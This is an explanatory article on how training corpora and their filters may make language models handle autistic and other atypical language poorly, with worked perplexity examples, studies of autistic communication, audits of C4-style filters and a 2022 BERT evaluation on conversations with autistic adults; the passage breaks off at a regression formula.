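# Why language models trained on web and news text handle autistic and other atypical language poorly, and the bias that results

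## How language models learn from text, and how autistic communication differs

A language model is a computer system that learns from text how probable words are in context, which lets it predict or produce text. Chatbots run on language models, as do many speech recognisers, translation services and programs that sort or grade writing. A model first learns from its pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that is mostly edited or public writing by people whose language is close to the norm. Autism is a lifelong neurodevelopmental condition that involves differences in social communication and restricted or repetitive patterns of behaviour and interest. Many autistic people speak differently from the majority, as do many people with dementia or with aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage). "Atypical language" is a statistical term for all such speech and writing, and implies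 no judgement.

A performance gap exists when a model makes more mistakes with one group's language than with another's on the same task. Distributional bias is a performance gap that occurs because one group's language is rarer in the training text. Anyone with the right recordings or texts can measure a gap, but showing that rarity caused it is harder, since poor audio, biased labels or a badly designed test can also cause one.

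### Learning by prediction

Most current models learn by next-word prediction. The model receives a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every word that could follow. The training program then compares those probabilities with the word that did follow, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this word would score a little higher next time. That step repeats across the whole corpus. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, so an invented word usually reaches the model in pieces.)

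In masked-word prediction, the training program hides some of the words in a sentence and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. Google's BERT, released in 2018, learned this way. Researchers tested it in 2022 on conversations with autistic and non-autistic adults.

During this stage, the model gives a high probability to phrases that appear often in its corpus and tends to give a low one to phrases that rarely appear, however clear they would be to a listener. It receives no separate instruction in what good English is. A large model can handle many sentences that nobody has written before, but it does so by generalising from the patterns in its corpus.

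The training described so far is called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set of examples for one task or group, such as a few thousand labelled messages or the transcripts from one clinic. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically give the model examples of good answers, ask people which answers they prefer, and train the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. Any of these stages can bias the model towards a majority norm. The labels on fine-tuning examples may come only from non-autistic people, or the raters in post-training may prefer conventional phrasing. If a finished assistant handles autistic language poorly, that alone doesn't show that the pretraining corpus is the cause.

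### Surprisal, perplexity and measures of error

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. Perplexity takes the average surprisal over a text of $N$ words and undoes the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(w_i)}$$

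Take the sentence "Paintings hang on walls", with invented probabilities.

| Word | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 1/256 | 8 |
| hang | 1/16 | 4 |
| on | 1/2 | 1 |
| walls | 1/8 | 3 |

The surprisals add up to 16 bits, an average of 4 per word, so the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick each word from 16 equally likely ones. If "near" replaces "on" with a probability of 1/512 and the other probabilities stay the same, the sum rises to 24 bits and the average to 6. Changing that one preposition quadruples the perplexity to 64.

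The preposition comes from a real case described by Leo Kanner, the psychiatrist who published one of the first accounts of autism in 1943. The child used "near" for paintings on a wall and corrected his father for saying "on". High perplexity shows that a wording is improbable given the training text, but it does not establish whether the child was wrong.

Masked models have no left-to-right order, so researchers who want a comparable figure hide each word in turn and average the results.

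Programs that sort texts or people into classes need other measures. A false positive is a flagged case that lacks the property in question, such as a human-written essay that a detector labels as machine-written. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that have the property) and recall (the share of cases with the property that the program flags), and it runs from 0 to 1. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. If a filter rejects 20 of 100 texts from one group and 10 of 100 from another, the odds ratio is (20/80) ÷ (10/90), or 2.25.

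### How autistic people communicate

Autistic people do not all talk in the same way, and some do not talk at all. The share who do not talk depends on who is counted. Kissine (2021), in *Autism, constructionism, and nativism*, estimates that around 30% never achieve functional verbal communication. *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review by de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), reports on two cohorts of adults followed since a childhood diagnosis, in which 35% and 46% did not have phrase speech.

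*Autistic language abilities are vastly more complex than "verbal" or "nonverbal"* (Dolan, 2026) describes a much larger study, based on caregivers' answers about 62,414 autistic people aged 4 to 22. The study classed 28.4% as nonspeaking, 34.4% as using single words, 24.1% as using single sentences and 13.2% as holding conversations in several sentences. The answers came through a language-therapy app, which families of fluent talkers have little reason to download, so the true share of fluent speakers is probably higher. Autistic people can also understand more complex language than they speak. In this sample, 22.3% spoke mainly in single words yet understood phrases that combine a noun with a colour, size or number.

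Most research misses this range because, as de Marchena and colleagues point out, the vast majority of autism studies recruit people without significant cognitive disability. Some people who speak little use picture boards or speech-generating devices, but most of the literature on those tools concerns children. Findings about wording therefore mainly describe people who speak. *Language in autism* (Schaeffer, Abd El-Raziq and colleagues, 2023) divides speaking autistic people into those whose grammar and sound structure match the non-autistic norm and those who have difficulty in these areas. Nearly all people in both groups differ from the norm in some aspect of pragmatics, the use of language in context, though the skills involved vary from person to person.

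Echolalia, the repetition of other people's words, is probably the best-known feature of autistic communication, and research on it deals mostly with children. Luyster, Zane and Wisman Weil (2022), in *Conventions for unconventional language*, distinguish immediate echoes from delayed ones, which can occur a year or more later. One child recited a television programme's sponsorship announcement with the original intonation. A girl called Mary cried "You got a splinter" whenever she was upset or in pain, because someone had said it to her when she had a splinter. Autistic adults describe similar uses. Repeating "would you like some more salad?" while holding out a plate can mean yes. Estimates of how many autistic children echo range from 25% to 91%, according to a systematic review cited in *A novel method for examining autistic children's comprehension of individual words* (2025). Young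 non-autistic children and adults with aphasia also echo.

A language model might easily predict most of a delayed echo such as a sponsorship announcement, because the words are ordinary text. But what the child means by it depends on a history that only a parent or teacher may know, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a model's interpretation is correct.

Other features would raise surprisal. Some autistic children reverse pronouns, as when one of Kanner's patients said "Do you want a bath?" for "I want a bath". Some speakers invent words or use existing ones in new ways. Luyster and colleagues quote a woman who "vamperated the train" and a child who called a hole in a sock a "temporary loss of knitting". Hans Asperger, the Austrian physician who described autistic children in 1944, recorded a child who could not do something "mündlich" (orally) but could do it "köpflich", which Probol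 and Mieskes translate as "headly" in *Autism Detection in Speech* (2024). None of these habits is universal. In one study of autistic children with functional speech, half used delayed echolalia, 26% reversed pronouns and 10.5% invented words.

Standard language tests can miss such differences. In *Normal but Different*, Zane and Grossman (2024) interviewed 19 autistic and 19 non-autistic people aged 10 to 18. The two groups had almost the same average score on a standard language test. Three non-autistic coders, who did not know which speakers were autistic, read the transcripts and marked anything that did not sound like a native speaker of American English or was not how someone would typically put it. They marked more in the autistic group's speech, mainly unusual meanings and word choices; the difference in grammatical errors was only marginally significant. The coders were in effect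 judging surprisal, using their own sense of English instead of a corpus.

Wu, Lam and To (2024), in *Spontaneous Generation of Unconventional Language and Its Link with Grammatical Performance*, recorded 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic Cantonese-speaking adults in Hong Kong. They counted the utterances that contained invented words, odd phrases or "pedantic" language, meaning overly formal expressions in casual talk. The lower quartile for the autistic group was 3.55% of utterances, above the upper quartile of 3.24% for the non-autistic group. The spread was about three times as wide among autistic speakers as among non-autistic speakers. Even so, three quarters of the autistic speakers used unconventional wording in fewer than 11% of their utterances, so most of what they said was conventional by the coders' standard.

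The pedantic category suggests that atypical language may not always be improbable to a model. Spoken Cantonese and standard written Chinese have different words for many things, including "drawer", and the coders counted the written word as pedantic when a speaker used it. Wu and colleagues didn't run a language model, but one trained mostly on written Chinese could well give the written word a higher probability than the casual one.

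Studies of comprehension give mixed results on how literally autistic people interpret language. De Marchena and colleagues report that autistic adults prefer literal readings, and quote one who had memorised so many idioms that they could translate them instantly. Difficulty with metaphor is largely linked to general language ability. Kissine describes experiments in which the same autistic participants had no trouble understanding indirect requests but identified irony no better than chance when tone of voice and facial expression gave no clue.

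Evidence on politeness is thinner and rests partly on what autistic people report. Many prefer a direct manner, which other autistic people welcome but non-autistic people sometimes find rude. Autistic people often consider it polite to ask questions that confirm a shared understanding, but non-autistic listeners may hear these as a challenge to authority. Japanese verb endings can mark an action as a favour to someone. In *Lexicogrammatical profiling of ASD*, Kato and Hanawa (2026) found that 64 autistic speakers aged 14 and over used one such ending less often than 71 non-autistic speakers did.

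All these findings come from speech, comprehension tests or personal accounts. None of the studies measured how autistic people write, although most language models learn from writing and many of their users write to them.

### Impairment or mismatch

Clinicians generally treat these differences as a pragmatic impairment. In their view, autistic people have lasting difficulty taking another person's perspective, which shows in their language whenever a conversation depends on what the other person knows or intends. Kissine's contrast between irony and indirect requests is good evidence for a version of this view because it predicts which tasks will be hard and which will not. Kato and Hanawa apply the same reasoning to word choice and interpret the missing favour-endings as a sign of trouble separating self from other. Their inference is weaker because they counted linguistic features without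 testing the cognitive abilities behind them, and a speaker might leave out the ending for stylistic reasons.

The rival account attributes much of the trouble to misunderstanding in both directions between autistic and non-autistic people, rather than to a defect on one side. Damian Milton named this the double empathy problem in 2012. It predicts that autistic people should communicate well with one another and that mixed pairs should struggle. A 2020 study of 72 adults found this pattern when participants passed a story along a chain, as in the game of Telephone. All-autistic chains kept as much of the story as all-non-autistic ones, and mixed chains lost more.

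*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated that study with 311 adults at three sites, in chains of six, using one fictional and one factual passage. Autistic chains again did about as well overall as non-autistic ones, though they lost details of the fictional story slightly faster. Unlike in the original study, mixed chains did no worse than the others. For the factual passage, the data supported a model that ignored the type of chain 125 times as strongly as one that included it. Ratings of rapport also did not fully fit the prediction. When people rated the partner they were telling the story to, non-autistic chains scored higher than both autistic and mixed ones. Everyone in the study spoke, and average IQ was high.

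Verbally fluent autistic adults can pass information to one another about as well as other people do, a finding that has held up and that counts against any blanket claim that they communicate poorly. The evidence that a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people causes the difficulty is weaker. In *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026), researchers at Ghent University showed 106 adults videos of autistic and non-autistic people in conversation and asked them to guess what the people in them had been thinking. Autistic viewers were no better at reading autistic people, and were less accurate overall. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that the idea is too poorly defined to test properly and should stay out of applied settings for now. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem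 Hypothesis*, replied that autism research urgently needs it as an alternative.

Some of a language model's errors count as errors whether autistic communication is seen as impaired or merely different. A speech recogniser is wrong if it writes down a word the speaker did not say, and so is a program that takes a sincere literal remark for sarcasm. The two accounts disagree when a model judges tone, coherence or quality. Suppose an autistic employee sends several questions to check an instruction, and a program that screens messages marks them as hostile. If the employee's pragmatics are at fault, one can say that the program has correctly predicted how most colleagues will react. If the two sides merely have different conventions, the program has mistaken courtesy for aggression, and so did any non-autistic annotators who agreed with it.

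Researchers often treat non-autistic communication as the standard before collecting any data. Reynolds, Benders and Verhagen (2026), in *Comparing to a neurotypical norm is normal in autistic language and communication research*, reviewed 249 studies published in 2023 and found that 49% compared autistic with non-autistic participants. Of the studies that predicted which group would do better, 60% predicted that autistic people would do worse and 4% that they would do better. A test of a language model rests on the same assumption if it counts the majority's reactions as the correct answers. The Ghent researchers instead scored every guess against the thoughts that the people in the videos had written down themselves.

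## What the training corpora contain and what their filters remove

Developers can make the majority's language the standard when they choose a model's training text, long before anyone tests the model. Google trained BERT on English Wikipedia and 7,185 self-published novels, as Gururangan, Card and colleagues recount in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had shared in posts with at least three upvotes. OpenAI did not release that corpus, so Gururangan and colleagues examined an open replica, OpenWebText, and found that mainstream news dominated it. The BBC and the Guardian each supplied 1.5% of the documents, and 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of them. Blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium were also among the most common sites.

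Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) to train its T5 model, using a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that C4's largest single source was Google's patent site, and that Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers also ranked in the top 25. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes C4 as heavily skewed towards Wikipedia, patents and US news.

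Newer corpora are far larger and come mostly from the open web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, gives a full breakdown of its pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 | 13.6% |
| Program code | 409 | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 | 2.6% |
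| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 51 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 | 0.04% |

The list has no separate entry for transcribed conversation or social media, though the web pages will include some forums and blogs. Researchers were still training new models on this mix in November 2026, as in *SwaFlow* (2026). *Apertus* (2025) trained a Swiss model on English text that came partly from several filtered web collections, all overlapping subsets of Common Crawl.

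Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's corpus in 2020 and makes up 0.04% of Dolma 3 Mix. Because developers now include so little edited text directly, the kind of English a model learns depends much more on how they filter web pages.

Outsiders can study those filters only where developers publish them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that the reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention how their developers filtered harmful text. Newer models have since replaced all four. The audits below cover open corpora and published filters, many of them several years old, so they cannot show what text the leading models of December 2026 learned from.

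### From crawl to corpus

Crawlers save public web pages, so the corpus excludes private messages and includes speech only if someone has transcribed and posted it. Organisations also run more sites than individuals do. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creators and classified about three quarters of them as belonging to organisations.

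Next, a program identifies the language of each page. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), this step discarded about half of all documents as not English. Filtering and deduplication then each removed about half of what remained. Some of the pages lost in language identification are in English. Lucy and colleagues found that one common language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed languages, and others contained product or place names that the program misidentified as foreign text. Text in other languages is much scarcer. The multilingual version of C4 holds 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

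Simple rules then remove pages that don't look like prose. C4's rules delete every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, along with very short lines and pages. Dodge and colleagues give the minimums as three words per line and five sentences per page, whereas *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives five words and three sentences. Either version suits articles but would delete much of a chat log or transcript, where people answer in a word or two and often leave out the full stop.

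Other rules target repetition. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) quotes the developers of one such rule, who explained that "excessive repetition is often linked with uninformative content". That is a fair description of spam but not of echolalia, and a page that transcribed many echoes might be filtered out, though none of these studies tested this.

C4 also drops any page that contains even one word from a list of "bad" words, first compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The filter removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, so the removed pages were longer than average. The researchers sorted 100,000 of these pages into topic clusters, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

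To see whose English the list removed, they ran a dialect classifier on every document. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, matched to US census data on race and ethnicity.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The odds of removal were about 11 times as high for documents labelled African American English as for those labelled White-aligned. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were labelled White-aligned and 0.07% African American English.

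Those labels are unreliable. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American Language to read texts from C4 that the same classifier had assigned to their variety. They found its features in 44.7% of texts where the classifier was 50 to 60% confident, but in only 23% where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the texts without those features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% therefore applies to a mixture of dialect, song lyrics and junk. Deas and colleagues also counted grammatical features with a separate program and found that all of them were less frequent after the blocklist was applied, which supports the direction of the original result but not its size.

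A more recent audit of text *about* groups, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's word list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure is probably not typical of the web, because the researchers oversampled cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

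### What counts as quality

After applying the rules, developers use a quality classifier to score each page by how closely it resembles text they regard as good. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was a simple statistical model, based on words and short phrases, that was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages from a random sample of the web. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

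Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. Scores were about one point higher where the share of college graduates was 17 percentage points higher, or where homes cost twice as much. Together, all the school and neighbourhood variables explained 14% of the variation between schools. Topic and form made more difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling the length raised it by nine.

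The filter's scores had little relation to other measures of quality. Reliable and unreliable news outlets scored equally well. On 12,100 English-language exam essays, the scores barely correlated with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12). Essays about advertising scored far above those answering a question about travelling in a group, which tended to draw out personal experience.

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on a random page from each of their sites and found that all ten favoured individuals over organisations. They had expected the reverse, because organisations can pay for editing. One widely used rule-based filter removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Commercial sites with lists of products did worst. Results for personal blogs varied between filters. When Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, the group of sites whose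 typical words included "blog" and "like" lost 16% of its pages under a GPT-3-style classifier and 21% under one that favours pages cited by Wikipedia. The rule-based filter removed fewer pages from that group than from almost any other.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar reversal when they counted mentions of named people. C4's word list removed 4.2% of sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men. A classifier modelled on Reddit-linked pages removed 33.1% of the sentences mentioning Western women and 44.6% of those mentioning Western men. A group can lose more text than others to one filter and less to another, so auditing one filter is not enough to determine how much of the group's language the final corpus contains.

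Current filters are often stricter than the one for GPT-3. The web text in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, is the top 10% of pages that had passed an earlier round of filtering, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). For the FineWeb-Edu corpus, a language model rated sample pages for educational value and a classifier learned to imitate the ratings. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests, while models trained on a more conversational collection did better on tests of common sense. The SmolLM2 team used a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% conversational collection. Developers who choose training text by test scores have little reason to keep unusual wording, because the tests rarely contain any.

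Deas and colleagues surveyed 12 corpora. The share of documents labelled African American Language ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu to 0.18% in a lightly filtered collection. The classifier used for both figures is of doubtful accuracy, but its error rates would have to differ greatly between corpora to explain a 200-fold difference. The researchers also ran 16 automatic filters on matched samples, and 13 scored the African American texts lower than the White-aligned ones.

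Deduplication removes repeated text. *SwaFlow* reports that it marks passages in 14.3% of documents in the web portion of Dolma 3 Mix but only 1.63% of the text, which suggests that most deleted passages are short. None of these audits measured whose writing deduplication removes.

None of these audits measured writing by autistic people or included disability as a category, and their findings on dialect do not simply carry over. A blocklist filters by vocabulary, and there is no evidence that autistic people use more of the listed words. Rules against short lines and repetition could plausibly remove a larger share of autistic language than of other language, at least in transcripts. A classifier that marks down "I" and "you" would lower the scores of autistic people's personal accounts, but no more than anyone else's. The formal wording that some autistic people favour could well raise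 a page's score. The audits therefore do not show whether the filters remove a disproportionately large or small share of autistic writing.

### What rarity costs

Even if no filter removed anything, a small group's language would still be rare. Suppose that 1% of a corpus comes from a group that uses some form 30% of the time where it could occur, and everyone else uses it 2% of the time. The form might be an unusual preposition or an overly formal verb. A model that cannot tell who is speaking learns the average:

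$$P(\text{form}) = 0.01 \times 0.30 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0228$$

When a member of the group uses the form, its surprisal is −log₂ 0.0228, or about 5.5 bits. A model fitted to the group would give the form its true probability of 0.30, and its surprisal would be 1.7 bits.

The difference of nearly 4 bits arises only when group members use the form. The other 70% of the time, they choose the ordinary wording, which the averaged model predicts slightly better than the fitted one. Over all opportunities, the group's average loss is 1.66 bits under the averaged model and 0.88 under the fitted one, a difference of 0.78. For the majority, the averaged model adds less than a thousandth of a bit. Over the whole corpus, the added loss averages less than a hundredth of a bit per opportunity, so training only weakly favors correcting the error.

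A filter would change little for such a model, because the majority's text already far outweighs the group's. By the same calculation, if filtering removed half of the group's text and none of anyone else's, the surprisal of the form would rise from 5.45 to 5.55 bits.

Real models, however, use context, which often reveals something about the speaker. The odds that the writer belongs to the group start at 1 to 99, and each use of the form multiplies them by 15, because a group member is 15 times as likely as anyone else to use it (0.30 ÷ 0.02).

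| Uses of the form so far | Probability that the writer belongs to the group | Probability of the form next time | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.3% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 13% | 5.7% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 21% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 97% | 29% | 1.8 |

The table overstates the model's performance because it assumes that the writer uses the form at every opportunity. If the writer used it in three of ten places, the model would be at 2.1 bits, still close to the 1.7 of a fitted model. If the group were autistic people, a statement such as "I'm autistic" could have much the same effect at once. Next-word training favours any internal adjustment that produces the same predictions as this calculation, although a language model doesn't carry it out as a separate step.

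Rarity alone therefore need not cause failure. It is more likely to cause failure when the text is short, since a single message gives the model little evidence of the writer's style, or when the model is too small to represent many styles. The model must also have been trained on enough of the group's language to recognise it. One per cent of Dolma 3 Mix would be 59 billion tokens, which is plenty, but a filter that removed nearly all of a group's text would leave the model with no pattern to switch to. Autistic people also differ from one another, so recognising that a writer is autistic would help a model predict the next word less than group membership does in this example.

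Evidence on whether models make such adjustments is indirect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared filtered web text with the unfiltered pool and found that the pool gave the best predictions if the model was large enough and trained long enough. Its best result came from a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The finding suggests that larger models can learn from messy text without getting worse at predicting other text. But the experiment measured average performance and did not measure how performance varied between groups of writers.

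Umair, Mertens and colleagues got less encouraging results with GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on transcripts of up to 28 conversations between students in *Can language models trained on written monologue learn to predict spoken dialogue?*. They then gave it pairs of turns in which either the expected speaker or the other one took the second turn. People anticipate the end of a turn more slowly when the wrong person is speaking. The model's word probabilities also changed with the speaker, but not in the way that human responses did. GPT-2 is very small and old, and the experiment varied who took the turn, not the speaker's social group. Still, it shows that a model can be given information about the speaker and use it poorly.

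None of this work establishes that filtering causes a performance gap. Dodge and colleagues call poor performance on minority text "a direct consequence" of removing it, but they did not compare models trained with and without the removed pages. The evidence is weaker for autistic language, because none of these studies measured how much of it the filters remove.

### Autistic writing and spoken language

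The web contains autistic people's writing. CRAE's *Who Tweets for the autistic community?* (2025), a summary from an autism research centre at University College London, describes Canfer Akbulut and Geoff Bird's study of more than five million tweets. They compared tweets from autistic people, parents of autistic children, advocacy groups led by autistic people and advocacy groups led by others, measuring how similar the language was around words the groups had in common. Autistic people's usage was closer to that of the autistic-led organisations, and parents' usage was closer to that of the other organisations. These differences disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the data.

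These results suggest that autistic people's tweets contain the kind of contextual cues that would let a model adjust. The cues may have more to do with opinion than with style, though. Two people can use the word "support" in different contexts because they want different things from a school, while their grammar and phrasing are the same. CRAE also points out that Twitter may not represent the wider community and that automatic sorting of so many accounts may introduce errors. And the study did not examine training corpora, so how many of these tweets any language model has learned from is unknown. (News coverage of autism is a separate influence. It affects what a model associates with the word "autistic", rather than how well it predicts autistic people's own sentences.)

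The corpora also represent spoken language poorly, whoever is speaking. Umair and colleagues note that writers can revise and readers can look back, whereas speakers plan as they go and get immediate reactions. Turns in the students' conversations averaged about eight words, so many of the shorter ones would fail C4's rule on line length. Even written dialogue is a poor substitute. Film subtitles contain fewer small reactions from listeners than real conversation does, and a larger share of them are negative. Umair and colleagues cite an experiment in which two chatbots trained on subtitles reproduced that pattern when they talked to each other.

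A high perplexity on a transcript of an autistic speaker can therefore come from either mismatch. In an invented example, a model has a perplexity of 20 on Wikipedia and 80 on the transcript, a difference of 2 bits per word. If its perplexity is 70 on a transcript of a non-autistic speaker, recorded and transcribed in the same way, speech accounts for 1.8 of those bits and the difference between the speakers for 0.2. The two mismatches can even have opposite effects, as with the Cantonese speakers who used written words in casual talk.

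More lenient filters would do little to make up the shortage of speech. Eleven of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested scored transcripts of African American speech above tweets and hip hop lyrics. The transcripts were scarce online, and the researchers concluded that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Transcripts of autistic speech are scarcer still. One study in Probol and Mieskes's survey recorded 28 children, 22 of them autistic, for up to five minutes each. At 150 words a minute, that would be up to about 21,000 words. A source that small would not qualify for pretraining Olmo 3, because the team considers only sources that could yield enough tokens to affect the model's abilities. It reserves small but valuable sources for a later stage.

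In the 2022 test of BERT, the speech of both autistic and non-autistic adults therefore differed from the novels and encyclopedia articles the model was trained on.

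## BERT on conversations with autistic and non-autistic adults

The claim that news and web text biases language models against autistic speakers comes from a short conference paper, *Evaluating the Performance of Transformer-based Language Models for Neuroatypical Language* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained BERT to label what people were doing as they talked. On two of the four labels, it made more mistakes with autistic adults than with non-autistic ones. The researchers interpreted this as a bias of "models trained primarily on news and web data", but their experiment could not show what caused it.

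*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two versions of the model, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Both are tiny by the standards of December 2026, and the numbers below don't show how well current models do.

Liu and colleagues wanted a program to label conversation transcripts, not to detect autism. Young autistic adults have low employment rates, and researchers give difficulty with social communication as one reason. Coaches who want to work on specific habits, such as how someone phrases a request, need to know which habits matter, and finding out means labelling transcripts by hand. A program that did the labelling would be of little use if it worked well only for people who didn't need the coaching, so the team measured its accuracy separately for autistic and non-autistic adults.

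### The conversations and their labels

The corpus first appeared in *Predicting pragmatic discourse features in the language of adults with autism* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021). By 2022 it held conversations with 16 autistic and 9 non-autistic adults aged 18 to 30, each paired with one of 11 non-autistic partners. All were monolingual speakers of American English with no history of intellectual disability or language impairment, and Yang and colleagues had required participants to have a verbal IQ of at least 80. The results therefore apply only to fluent autistic adults.

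Each pair did two tasks. In the map task, both people had a map of the same area, but some labels and obstacles differed. The participant led this task and had to direct the partner to a position marked on the participant's own map. In the island task, the two had equal roles. They looked at pictures of objects and agreed on which to take to a desert island.

Students transcribed the recordings and divided them into 9,433 utterances, each roughly a clause with whatever modifies it.

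| Speakers | Utterances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic participants | 3,091 | 32.8% |
| Non-autistic participants | 1,846 | 19.6% |
| Partners of autistic participants | 2,842 | 30.1% |
| Partners of non-autistic participants | 1,654 | 17.5% |

(The 2021 paper attributes 9,267 utterances to the participants alone, 62% of them to autistic people. That can't be right if the later breakdown is, and the earlier count almost certainly included the partners.)

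Annotators rated every utterance from 1 to 3 for politeness, uncertainty, and informativeness. For politeness, "go back" scored 1 and "if you could make a turn" scored 3. For uncertainty, a plain statement scored 1 and "I have no idea" scored 3. For informativeness, "over there" scored 1 and "near the red pandas" scored 3, because it identified a place on the map. Annotators also labeled each utterance's function, or dialog act, choosing from twelve that included commands, requests for information, niceties, and backchannels such as "mm-hm" that show someone is listening.

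The annotators were undergraduates studying computer science together with linguistics or psychology. Two of them rated each utterance, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.70 for politeness, 0.76 for uncertainty and 0.83 for informativeness. For dialog acts, two annotators independently labelled 60% of the utterances. Their alpha was also 0.83, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. One of them then labelled the rest, and the other reviewed those labels.

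Politeness was the least reliable label. In the 2021 version its alpha was only 0.57, even though the annotators gave the same rating 92% of the time. Most utterances in these conversations are neither polite nor rude, so two people who rated nearly everything 2 would almost always agree, even if they couldn't recognise politeness.

### How BERT did with each group

The team fine-tuned a separate model for each label, using the fine-tuning toolkit that van der Goot, Üstün and colleagues (2020) presented in *Massive Choice, Ample Tasks (MaChAmp)*. BERT converts the text into a list of numbers for each token. A small added layer takes the numbers for a marker at the start of the text and outputs a probability for each possible label. Fine-tuning adjusts both this layer and BERT itself to make the annotators' label more probable. One version of the model received only the utterance to be labelled,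 and the other also received the previous utterance. The added context improved the labelling of dialog acts but made no significant difference to the ratings. The team used the version with context for all its group comparisons.

They trained each model on all the conversations but one and tested its predictions on the one left out, repeating this for every conversation. The training data therefore never included the participant being tested. It often included the partner, though, because 11 partners served 25 participants. This overlap could improve the partners' scores but doesn't affect the comparison between autistic and non-autistic participants. Holding out individual speakers instead gave similar results.

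The table gives F1, averaged over the possible values of each label so that common values count for more.

| Label | Autistic participants | Non-autistic participants | Partners of autistic participants | Partners of non-autistic participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Uncertainty | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Informativeness | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
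| Dialog act | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Between the two groups of participants, the differences for uncertainty and informativeness were not statistically significant. Those for politeness and dialog acts were.

The four-point gap in politeness is more serious than it looks. A program that gave every utterance the most common rating would have been right 83% of the time for both groups. BERT was right 86% of the time for autistic participants and 89% for non-autistic ones, so it improved on that program only about half as much for the autistic group. Because the program does equally well for both groups, the gap can't be due to one group having more neutral utterances.

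Similar accuracy also does not guarantee that a model treats two groups alike. In the island task, Yang and colleagues found that annotators rated autistic participants as more uncertain than non-autistic ones, with averages of 1.39 and 1.22. An earlier BERT-based model predicted averages of 1.37 and 1.40 for the same utterances. A coach who relied on these predictions would have missed the difference. Liu and colleagues did not report whether their newer model tended to overestimate or underestimate uncertainty.

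### Thousands of utterances but 25 people

The significance tests used logistic regression, which models the odds that BERT labelled an utterance correctly. For utterance $i$ by speaker $j$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta A_j + u_j$$

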